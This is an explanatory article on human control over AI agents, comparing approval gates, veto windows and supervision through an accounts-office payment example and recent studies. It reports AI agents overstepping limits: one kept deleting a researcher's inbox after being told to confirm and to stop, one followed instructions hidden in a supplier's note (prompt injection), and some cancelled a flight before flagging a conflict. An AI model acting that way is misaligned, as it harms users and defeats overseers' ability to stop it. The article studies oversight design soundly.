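# Meaningful Human Control and the Ability to Refuse AI Actions in Time

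## What human control means and how to test whether refusal is possible

Meaningful human control over an automated system is control that works in practice and not only on paper. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, but companies and public authorities, like armed forces, also put people in charge of AI systems. Those people vary widely in what they can still prevent the systems from doing.

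Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) pay its suppliers. The agent misreads an invoice for £4,800 and queues a payment of £48,000. Under company policy, the head of accounts is the "human in the loop". Whether she can stop the payment depends on details that such a policy can easily leave out. The payment may wait for her approval, or it may go out after sixty seconds unless she cancels it. She may see the invoice next to the amount, or only one line in a list of 140. Her cancel button may remove the payment from the queue, or only stop the agent from starting new ones.

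She can refuse in only some of these versions. A refusal is a person's decision to prevent or stop an AI action, and it counts as a refusal only if it changes the outcome. The refusal window opens when she could first learn of the payment and closes at the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the payment's effects. This point can come well before the agent finishes its work. For example, once the bank has released the money, switching off the agent does not bring the money back.

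### Why a person's presence was not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. The paper responded to a defence minister's promise in the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note seemed to allow something else. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches for targets and reports them to a supervisor, and said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

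The promise and the note are compatible if "human control" covers anybody who sets the parameters of a mission. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always does that, and called it "clearly not sufficient human control". The group said the operator needs adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. The group applied these requirements to individual attacks, because control over a long series of attacks is not meaningful when each one needs its own timely consideration. The head of accounts has the same problem if she releases a day's 140 payments with one click.

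Three years later, in a background paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, Article 36 (2016) derived the phrase from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control anything in a substantive sense. The second premise matters for the accounts office because it means that a person can be present, and nothing can happen until she acts, without her being in control.

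The 2016 paper also included the potential for timely intervention, which was missing from the 2013 list. Article 36 argued that a commander's knowledge becomes outdated while a weapon operates, as people enter the area or the commander's intentions change. A system that runs longer may therefore need a way to stop it. In equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control.

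Critics objected that "meaningful" is vague. The group more or less agreed, and replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same work undone, namely to say what the control consists of. The complaint has lasted. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, report that several states still consider the term too ambiguous for making law. The two researchers, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, build on a more workable description from a NATO research group: people have control when they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not. An earlier NATO team had broken control down into six dimensions:

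- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide and to act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do

Each is a matter of degree. A person can do well on five of them and still fail for want of time.

Boardman and McNeish also describe a failure that diplomats have begun to call nominal human control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame, and gives that person too little time, understanding or power to affect what the system does.

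### Gates and switches

The usual terms, a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", do not separate nominal control from real control. People use "in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training data and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces these spatial terms with a causal question, asking what happens if the person contributes nothing.

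A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without them. If the process produces its decision anyway, and the person can only prevent, change or override it, the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

By this definition the company's policy may be false. If the payment leaves after sixty seconds unless somebody cancels it, the head of accounts is on the loop, whatever her job description says. She has a switch, so her silence counts as consent, and the £48,000 goes out even if she is at lunch. At a gate, her silence would count as refusal and the supplier would have to wait for his money.

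In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. Refusal becomes harder in the middle of the scale, which Inagaki (2003) reproduces in *Adaptive Automation*. Inagaki (2016) also lists a level 6.5, which he and two colleagues added in 1998.

| Level | What the computer does | What follows if the person stays silent |
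|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead when the time runs out |
| 6.5 | Announces what it is going to do, then acts | The action goes ahead, and an objection would not have stopped it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The action has already happened |

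Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the scale, from gate to switch. Inagaki, who studies pilots and plant operators, puts the break in the same place, since the human remains the final authority at level 5 and below but may lose that position from level 6 upwards.

Level 6 is sometimes safer than level 5. Inagaki describes a level 6 system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is near, and takes over the controls if the pilot does not respond. A pilot who stays silent may be confused or overloaded, and a system that treated silence as refusal would let the aircraft crash. It is safer to treat silence as refusal when the danger comes from acting, as in the accounts office, and as consent when it comes from failing to act, as in the aircraft.

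Level 6.5 is easy to mistake for level 6 because in both cases a message reaches the person before the action. A screen that announces "paying £48,000 in 60 seconds" but has no working cancel button only gives notice.

One person can also be a gate for some actions and a switch for others. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. Similarly, a head of accounts might have to approve every new supplier but only be able to veto payments to existing ones. An auditor learns very little from a description of her as "in the loop" unless it names the action.

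### Correction during, after and in advance

People who work as switches can intervene at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three types of correction. In synchronous correction, a person watches the system at work and can step in at once. In asynchronous correction, a person reviews logs daily or weekly and changes how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory correction, a person sets boundaries before the system runs and revises them based on what it does.

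Baum and Laux distinguish synchronous from asynchronous oversight by whether a person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, and they say explicitly that speed is not the difference. If the company holds all payments until five o'clock and the head of accounts reviews them at half past four, she may see the wrong payment six hours after the agent queued it. Her review is still synchronous, with a delay, because the money has not moved. If the bank releases the money instantly and an alert reaches her one second later, her correction is asynchronous. She can change the agent's settings for tomorrow, but the supplier already has today's £48,000.

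Only synchronous correction lets a person on the loop refuse a particular action. Anticipatory correction applies to the whole class of actions, and it is sometimes the only correction possible. In Baum and Laux's example, automatic emergency braking is over before a driver could object, although the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity. Boardman and McNeish add that real-time supervision can be impossible when an enemy jams communications, when there are more systems than people can watch, or when the information is too complex for a person to process. Prior control may then be the only kind available, and the people who set the limits have to foresee the legal and moral complications that a supervisor would otherwise handle as they arose.

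Specialists define "oversight" in conflicting ways, so the word alone does not show which of these powers a person has. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for operational measures before or during a system's use, and "oversight" for governance and review afterwards. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if some form of control is available, as when an alarm alerts a person who can then intervene. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone outside the decision chain who is prepared and able to intervene, so having to approve every output does not by itself make a clerk an overseer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include both stopping single outputs in real time and the slower work of developers and compliance officers. A company could truthfully report "human oversight" under at least one of these definitions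 even if nobody there could have stopped the payment.

Gaube and colleagues explain more helpfully that, to intervene, a person must understand that something is wrong and have enough causal influence to do something about it. People who understand the problem but lack that influence carry responsibility for a harm they had no means of preventing.

### The refusal test

Two short calculations combine these requirements from the works above, none of which presents them as arithmetic. Article 36 and the NATO group call for sufficient time, Baum and Laux require that intervention come before the effect, and Gaube and colleagues pair understanding with influence. A similar criterion in LUMINA-30, a self-published framework from 2026, is whether people can still refuse effectively before the consequences become irreversible.

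One calculation concerns time. A refusal succeeds only if

notice + understand + decide + transmit + halt < refusal window

where "transmit" is the time the command takes to reach the system and "halt" the time the system takes to stop. Say the head of accounts needs 20 seconds to notice the alert, 45 to compare the payment with the invoice and 10 to make up her mind, and that the command and the halt take 5 seconds together. The total is 80 seconds. If the company holds payments for 60 seconds, she fails, and the money leaves 20 seconds before her refusal takes effect. With a hold of 120 seconds she succeeds and has 40 seconds to spare. She is equally competent and equally diligent in both cases.

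The 20 seconds before she looks up use up part of the window, because it opens as soon as she could learn of the payment. The 80-second figure is for one occasion. If it is her average, a 120-second hold will still be too short on some days. Slowness doesn't cause this problem at an approval gate, because the payment doesn't go through until she approves it.

When an engine fails during the takeoff run, the pilot should abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it has already reached V1. Inagaki describes how the pilot has only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to throttle back. He modelled the expected losses, allowing for false alarms and for pilots who hesitate, and proved that neither the human nor the computer should make the decision at every speed. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1. Very close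 to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

Part of the problem is the second term of the sum. The cockpit display reads "Engine failure", which means "abort" before V1 and "continue" after it, so the pilot has to work out which applies. Inagaki's analysis favoured a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead. Yet when he and two colleagues tested better displays, decisions were still less accurate when pilots had sole authority than when authority passed between human and computer. Good design can shorten the time a person needs, but not always by enough.

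The other calculation concerns probability, since a person with plenty of time may still let a wrong action through. For a wrong action, the chance that somebody stops it is

shown in time × recognised as wrong × acted on × stop works

With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, the result is 0.34. Out of 100 wrong payments, 90 appear on the screen in time. The head of accounts recognises 45 of them as wrong and tries to stop 36, and the system stops about 34. About two thirds of the wrong payments still go through, although no single stage looks disastrous and the stop button almost always works. A perfect button would raise the number stopped only from 34 to 36. If she recognised 80 per cent of the wrong payments on the screen instead of half, it would rise to about 55.

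A person may fail to recognise a problem because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, or approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as she answers many requests. Whether she acts on a problem she does recognise depends partly on stop authority, which means that the organisation acknowledges her right to halt the system, gives her the means to do so and does not penalise her for it.

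The factors may depend on one another, so measuring each separately and multiplying the results can mislead. Each factor has to be measured on the cases that passed the previous stage. A stop button that works 95 times in 100 in a drill may work less often for subtle errors, because they take longer to recognise and the payment may already be on its way. If the button works for only half of the errors she acts on, the product falls from 0.34 to 0.18. Improving one factor can also make another worse. A system that displays every payment raises the chance that the wrong one appears in time, but it may show her so many that she stops reading them.

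The test is also limited because it counts only the wrong actions that a person stops. A head of accounts who refused every payment could score very well while blocking all the correct ones. Delay and mistaken refusals therefore need to be weighed separately.

### Five arrangements

Organisations that want a person in charge can choose from five main arrangements. Under an approval gate, nothing happens until a person says yes. Under supervision with a veto window, the action goes ahead unless a person objects in time. Under delegation within limits, a person authorises a class of actions beforehand and sets limits on purpose, place, time, money or permissions. For example, the agent might be allowed to pay known suppliers up to £5,000 each. That limit would block a £48,000 payment without anyone watching, but it would not stop the agent from paying £4,800 on a £480 invoice it had misread.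 Simulated approval hands the decision to another AI system, which judges what the person authorised or would accept. In delayed review, a person examines the action after it has taken effect.

Four of these fit the scheme of Baum and Laux. The approval gate is their gate, the veto window corresponds to synchronous correction, delegation within limits to anticipatory correction, and delayed review to asynchronous correction. Simulated approval does not fit, because their categories describe what humans contribute. An AI stand-in can hold up an action as a gate does, but no person takes part in the decision.

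An approval gate can also weaken without any change to the software. The head of accounts still has to click before any payment leaves, but she has stopped reading what she approves. This is procedural sign-off, commonly called rubber-stamping, in which a person gives a required approval without real examination. Baum and Laux still class it as a gate because the click remains necessary, but they deny that it amounts to oversight. Manheim and Homewood call the result "a veneer of human oversight" where the person's job is to approve a decision that the computer has already made. In the terms of the test, every wrong payment reaches her in time and she has full power to stop it, but her chance of recognising the error has fallen close to zero.

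## The case for human approval before each consequential action

Of the five arrangements, only an approval gate requires a person to approve each action. A payment doesn't go through unless the head of accounts approves it, so she has no deadline for refusing. When she approves a payment, the company knows who chose to make it. Under a veto window, a payment goes through if she doesn't object, and the log may not show whether she considered it or never saw it.

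The wait is often a small price, since a correct payment approved tomorrow is only a day late.

These advantages disappear if the agent can act without approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. She had given the model an instruction, but no separate software enforced it.

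### How a gate works

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program called PunkGo that checks and records what an agent does on a person's own computer. Whoever authorises the agent can list the kinds of action that need approval. When the agent proposes one of these, PunkGo logs the request, puts the action on hold and notifies the agent. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with work that needs no approval.

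PunkGo can't stop a payment that the agent makes through an external command, because the agent runs such commands itself and submits only the result for approval. To stop a payment, the gate has to sit between the agent and the bank. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from the company that develops the system, describes such a design, in which the component that carries out actions rejects any request without a signed authorisation for exactly that action.

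The approver then needs enough information to judge the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a screen that repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the actual file and recipient, taken from a trusted record instead of the agent's description. The screen also states in one sentence the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it, with links to the evidence. For the head of accounts, that sentence might read, "This would pay £48,000 against an invoice for £4,800."

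LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, reject or edit each action, according to the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety priorities with more than 100 contributors. For a payment, editing could mean correcting the amount.

If she does nothing and the request expires, that has to count as a rejection. Otherwise the gate becomes a veto window, and a payment requested as she leaves the office goes through overnight. Zhang and Fatmi both treat expiry as rejection. The rejection also has to last, since her refusal only delays the payment if the agent can resubmit it every minute until somebody approves it. PunkGo discourages this by deducting from the agent's activity budget for each rejected or expired request.

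Approval can also go stale. Suppose the agent requests the corrected payment of £4,800 at nine, a colleague pays the same invoice by hand at noon, and the head of accounts approves the agent's request at three. The agent would then pay the supplier a second time. PunkGo repeats its checks on an approved action, but these cover the agent's status and permissions and would not reveal the colleague's payment. Fatmi's design ties each authorisation to a snapshot of the policy and the recorded state of the system, and refuses the action if either has changed. That would catch the duplicate if the snapshot included the ledger. However, a snapshot that included too much would also cancel approvals over irrelevant changes, and the head of accounts would have to review those requests again.

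The danger is greater for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that windows can change between an agent's check and its click. The agent may therefore click a different button from the one a person approved.

### Approving a plan or approving each step

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) sets out to improve the "plan mode" of coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. In this mode, the agent explores the code, drafts a plan of which files it would change and how, and waits for the developer to approve or revise it. The developer can correct a misunderstanding before the agent has built anything on it. If the agent instead asks for approval at a single step, much of the work may already rest on the mistake.

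A plan can look sound and still depend on facts it leaves out. One engineer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction that another team had documented deep in its wiki. Another engineer said some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

The agent may also depart from the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the plans given to coding agents as "only advisory and without enforcement". It compares the agents' actions in 21,120 runs, using four models, with the plan in their instructions, which was usually to find the bug, reproduce it, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan least closely. Newer models may do better, but a developer who approves a plan has no assurance that the agent will follow it unless separate software compares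 each action with the plan.

Step approval catches such departures because the person sees each action before it happens. But the person can miss the combined effect of several steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and allowed the agent to send files, and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file breaks the user's rule. Plan approval would also have missed this, because the agent read the note only after it had started work.

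Showing the approver every earlier step only partly helps. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors in a long list of an agent's steps. The assembled summary from Hossain and colleagues seemed to help overall, but not when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

An organisation can have a person approve the plan and then each consequential step. An error in the plan's assumptions could still go unnoticed, because every step would match the plan the person had approved.

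### Approval by two people

Many accounts offices require two signatures on large payments, and some laws require two people to verify particular decisions. The benefit depends on whether the second person actually checks. Suppose each approver, working alone, catches half of the wrong payments. If their mistakes are independent, the second catches half of those the first missed, so only 25 of every 100 wrong payments get through.

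Now suppose each approver relies on the other. The first expects a second check and catches only 30 of the 100 wrong payments. The second sees a colleague's signature and catches 7 of the remaining 70. As a result, 63 wrong payments go out, compared with 50 if one person had checked them carefully and alone.

Two careful people can also make the same mistake if they read the same misleading screen. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes this problem among AI agents. It cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. When agents vote, the report recommends hiding the other answers at first and varying the order in which agents contribute. The same precaution makes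 sense for people, so the second approver could examine the invoice before learning what the first decided, preferably using the original document rather than the agent's summary.

Two approvers also block more correct payments. If each wrongly refuses 5 in 100 and their errors are independent, together they will block nearly 10 in 100. The reviewing time also doubles.

### How many actions one person can examine

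Suppose the agent proposes 400 actions a day and each takes three minutes to examine. Examining them all would take 20 hours. One person working eight hours without a break can examine 160, so the other 240 have to wait. After five days the queue holds 1,200 actions, which would take that person seven and a half days to clear, even if no new ones arrived.

Three minutes per action may be too long or too short. The 113 people in Yan's study supervised a simulated assistant, and those who had to decide on all 18 of its actions took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action. At that speed, one person could decide on 400 actions in under an hour. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 33 to 39 seconds with the full evidence. With the full evidence, 400 decisions would take about four hours.

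Participants in both studies judged prepared cases from the information on the screen, without having to find a contract or ring a supplier. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), effective approval requires the approver to judge each decision as an expert in the task, anticipate unintended results and keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions. Three minutes is not much time for that. Requiring approval for every action is therefore most practical when the decisions are simple, and becomes less so as they need more investigation.

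At three minutes each, the company has four ways out.

| Choice | What happens to the 400 actions | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Three people examine them all | Two more salaries |
| Fewer actions | The agent proposes only 160 | 240 tasks go undone or back to staff |
| Shallower review | One person spends 72 seconds on each | She recognises fewer errors |
| Sorting | She examines up to 160 and the rest go ahead | Nobody examines the other 240 beforehand |

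A company that doesn't decide how to handle excess approval requests is likely to end up with shallower review, because reviewers can speed up without anyone's permission. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

### Which actions count as consequential

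Bengio and colleagues accept that, as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". They recommend requiring human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing these requirements for agents that prove reliable. They cite a framework from Singapore's government with four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. A payment ten times a supplier's usual bill could set off at least two of them.

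In the accounts office, sorting actions by reversibility might leave 150 of the 400 daily actions for a person to approve, because they send money or messages outside the company. At three minutes each, these take seven and a half hours, which fits into one person's day. The other 250 are draft letters and ledger entries that staff can easily correct, although somebody has to notice a wrong ledger entry before other people rely on it. Letting ledger entries through without approval therefore assumes that somebody will check them later.

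Agent products differ in how they involve the user. Bengio and colleagues describe three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. It asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks altogether. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found few options between frequent interruptions and an AI reviewer that made the decisions with little transparency or user control. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. They could not set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

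The objection to sorting is that somebody, or something, must decide which actions are consequential before any person looks at them. Yan tested a language model on this task by having it read descriptions of 120 software tools and label what each could do, such as spend money, send messages or delete files. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the system failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. If it missed the same share of the 150 consequential actions, 21 a day would bypass the head of accounts. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate for ordinary ones may be lower. But the descriptions in the test were honest, and no central authority verifies descriptions in practice, so the rate could be higher where they are misleading. The model also labelled each tool, not each use of it, so payments of £5 and £48,000 would get the same label.

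Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced the miss rate only from 14 to 11 per cent, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. It also raised the share of harmless tools that were stopped or queried from 4 to 7 per cent. People are also cautious when they set the rules themselves. When 35 of Yan's participants set rules for four types of action, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still needed their approval.

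A fixed rule, such as approval for every payment above £500, avoids the model's errors and is easy to inspect. But it may miss important choices that don't look like actions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) concerns consequential choices that agents never tell the user about, including assumptions they make when instructions are incomplete. An agent might decide that two similar invoices are separate debts rather than duplicates, then request two unremarkable payments. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that approval prompts can come after the meaningful decision.

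Despite this objection, the gate is still useful because a person has to approve whatever reaches it. But its protection depends on how well actions are sorted. By setting the threshold, the company has in effect approved every action below it in advance.

### What the gate gives up

If each decision takes three minutes, one approver can review only 20 consequential actions an hour, however fast the agent works. A second agent with the same workload needs a second approver. Zhu and Cai note that confirming every action can remove the value of delegating the work.

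Requiring approval delays unattended work the most. If the agent reaches a payment at six in the evening and the head of accounts returns at nine the next morning, the payment waits for 15 hours. With a system like PunkGo, the agent can carry on with other tasks, but only until all the remaining tasks depend on her answer.

Waiting for approval can cause harm. If an agent needs permission to shut an intruder out of the company's network, the intruder can keep copying files until somebody replies. Treating silence as refusal is then the dangerous choice, as in Inagaki's combat aircraft.

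## The case for supervision with a power to interrupt

A supervised agent doesn't wait for permission, so it would shut the intruder out at once. A person watching could undo this if the alarm was false.

Supervision also lets a person choose where to look. Examining all 400 daily actions would take the head of accounts 20 hours. She could instead glance at each for eight seconds, which takes 53 minutes, and spend three minutes on each of the 40 that look odd, which takes two hours. She would have most of the afternoon left to look for patterns that no single payment reveals, such as a supplier whose bank details have changed twice in a week.

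Baum and Laux argue that a prepared supervisor may protect people better than someone who clicks through every request, partly because she has some distance from the work. Someone who must approve each payment is part of the payment process, so she knows it well but may be less critical of it.

However, this compares good supervision with bad approval, and a careful approver would presumably do better than an inattentive supervisor. Baum and Laux themselves warn that moving a person from approving actions to supervising them with the power to interrupt can make her job harder, because she has to stay alert to a process she is not actively shaping.

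### Three forms of supervision

In continuous monitoring, a person watches the agent work and has a control that stops it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* notes that users of OpenAI's Operator can also take over the browser and do a step by hand. If the supervisor leaves her desk, the agent carries on. She needs to know what the agent is doing at each moment and, Gaube and colleagues add, to notice signs of trouble and interpret them correctly. She can't read everything the agent writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5. She therefore depends on summaries, and may never see an error that a summary leaves out.

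With a fixed veto window, the supervisor needs to see the action, the evidence for it and the time remaining. If nobody is there, every payment goes out when its time expires. Even a supervisor at her desk can run out of time if many actions arrive together. If the agent queues 30 payments at once, each with a two-minute window, she has an average of four seconds for each, whereas a gate would hold all 30 until she had read them. The company could limit the number of windows open at once, but that would slow the agent towards her pace.

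With alerts, the supervisor doesn't have to watch at all, because software looks for signs of trouble and notifies her when it finds one. The alert has to reach her wherever she is and include enough background for her to take over a task she hasn't been following. Somebody also has to decide what sets it off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervisors need a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. Suppose 4 of the 400 daily actions are wrong, and the software flags 3 of them along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. The head of accounts gets 23 alerts a day, 20 of them false, and gets no alert for the fourth wrong action. If nobody answers an alert, the software may hold the flagged action, in which case the alert works as a gate, or let it go ahead after a while, depending on how the company has set it up.

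### How people supervise a coding agent

Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that keeping a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move towards supervision. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

Some users of coding agents have already made this move. The best evidence is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made by customers' agents through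 Anthropic's programming interface, which the researchers could analyse only one at a time. For privacy reasons, they could not read the underlying conversations, so Claude classified how difficult the tasks were, how involved humans were and why interruptions occurred.

The study measures Claude Code's work in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

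By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action, but users can tell it to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around 10 sessions.

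Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that advice, because such a rule would make its agents slower to use.

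The sample of tool calls is consistent with this account. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. If that estimate is right, a late interruption would often still be useful.

### What the interruptions can and cannot prove

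Experienced users may interrupt more because they are supervising actively, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, and they may have supervised differently from the start.

More interruptions do not necessarily mean more refusals, because a new user can refuse an action at the approval prompt, before there is anything to interrupt. Total refusals could therefore fall with experience even as interruptions rise.

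Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats the rise in interruptions among users in general as a sign of active monitoring, and the fall among its staff as a sign that the agent needed less help. Both may be true, but then the number of interruptions alone isn't enough to tell whether people are supervising well.

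In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already received enough help (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). Some of the corrections must have prevented mistakes, but the study does not distinguish interruptions made before a mistake from those made after it.

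The study also lacks a count of the turns that someone should have interrupted. Suppose users interrupt 9 turns in 100 and are right every time. They caught 90 per cent of the problems if 10 turns needed interrupting, but only 30 per cent if 30 did. Asking users wouldn't settle how many needed it, since a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people often don't notice their own lapses in oversight.

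Coding is also a favourable case for supervision because, as Anthropic points out, a developer can run and test the agent's code before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking work may take as much expertise as doing it, and the head of accounts can't send a payment to test whether it is correct.

### Agents that stop to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarify a vague request (13 per cent), obtain missing passwords or access (12 per cent) and get approval or confirmation before acting (11 per cent).

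Such a pause is valuable to a supervisor because her silence again counts as refusal while the agent waits for an answer, and she can turn her attention to a question that needs it. But the agent will pause only if it recognises that it should ask.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether AI agents ask for missing information when they need it. In each of 300 programming and database tasks, they removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential facts that an agent could not guess. Most of these gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing fact only when asked about it specifically. The models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when given all the facts at the start, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask.

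That was in April 2026, and models have improved quickly since. The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original paper, a score of 38 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 per cent and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, about 80.

It also matters to a supervisor whether the agent stops before doing anything irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task that the agent should carry out and another that is identical except for a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as conflicting evidence or a tool that fails. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 81 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out, but in only 59 per cent of those where they should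 have stopped.

The models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and by then the user could no longer refuse the cancellation. In 74 per cent of the cases where a reason to stop emerged during the work and the agent failed to stop, the warning was in a result that the agent had received before it went ahead. The newest models came out after this test, and their HiL-Bench scores suggest that they would do better.

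Even a well-timed question may not get a useful answer. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague knows every missing fact and is always available, but real people are less reliable. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), 19 participants helped agents with planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. After an agent produced an incorrect plan, 43 per cent of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of a simulated user's replies.

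A more basic limitation is that an agent asks only when it is uncertain. The agent that read £4,800 as £48,000 may not be uncertain, and so not ask. If the head of accounts looks at payments only when the agent raises a question, the agent's judgement determines which ones she can refuse. She still needs a way to find errors the agent has not noticed, and a stop control that works without its cooperation.

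### One supervisor for many agents

Supervision saves a person's time, and people tend to use that time to run more agents. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly do so. Most worked with two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. One had handed small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

The developers said that errors and requests for clarification needed immediate attention, but these were also the signals they missed most often. One described returning to a session and finding that "it's stuck there". Missing a signal only delays the work if the agent waits for an answer, but under a veto window the action would go ahead.

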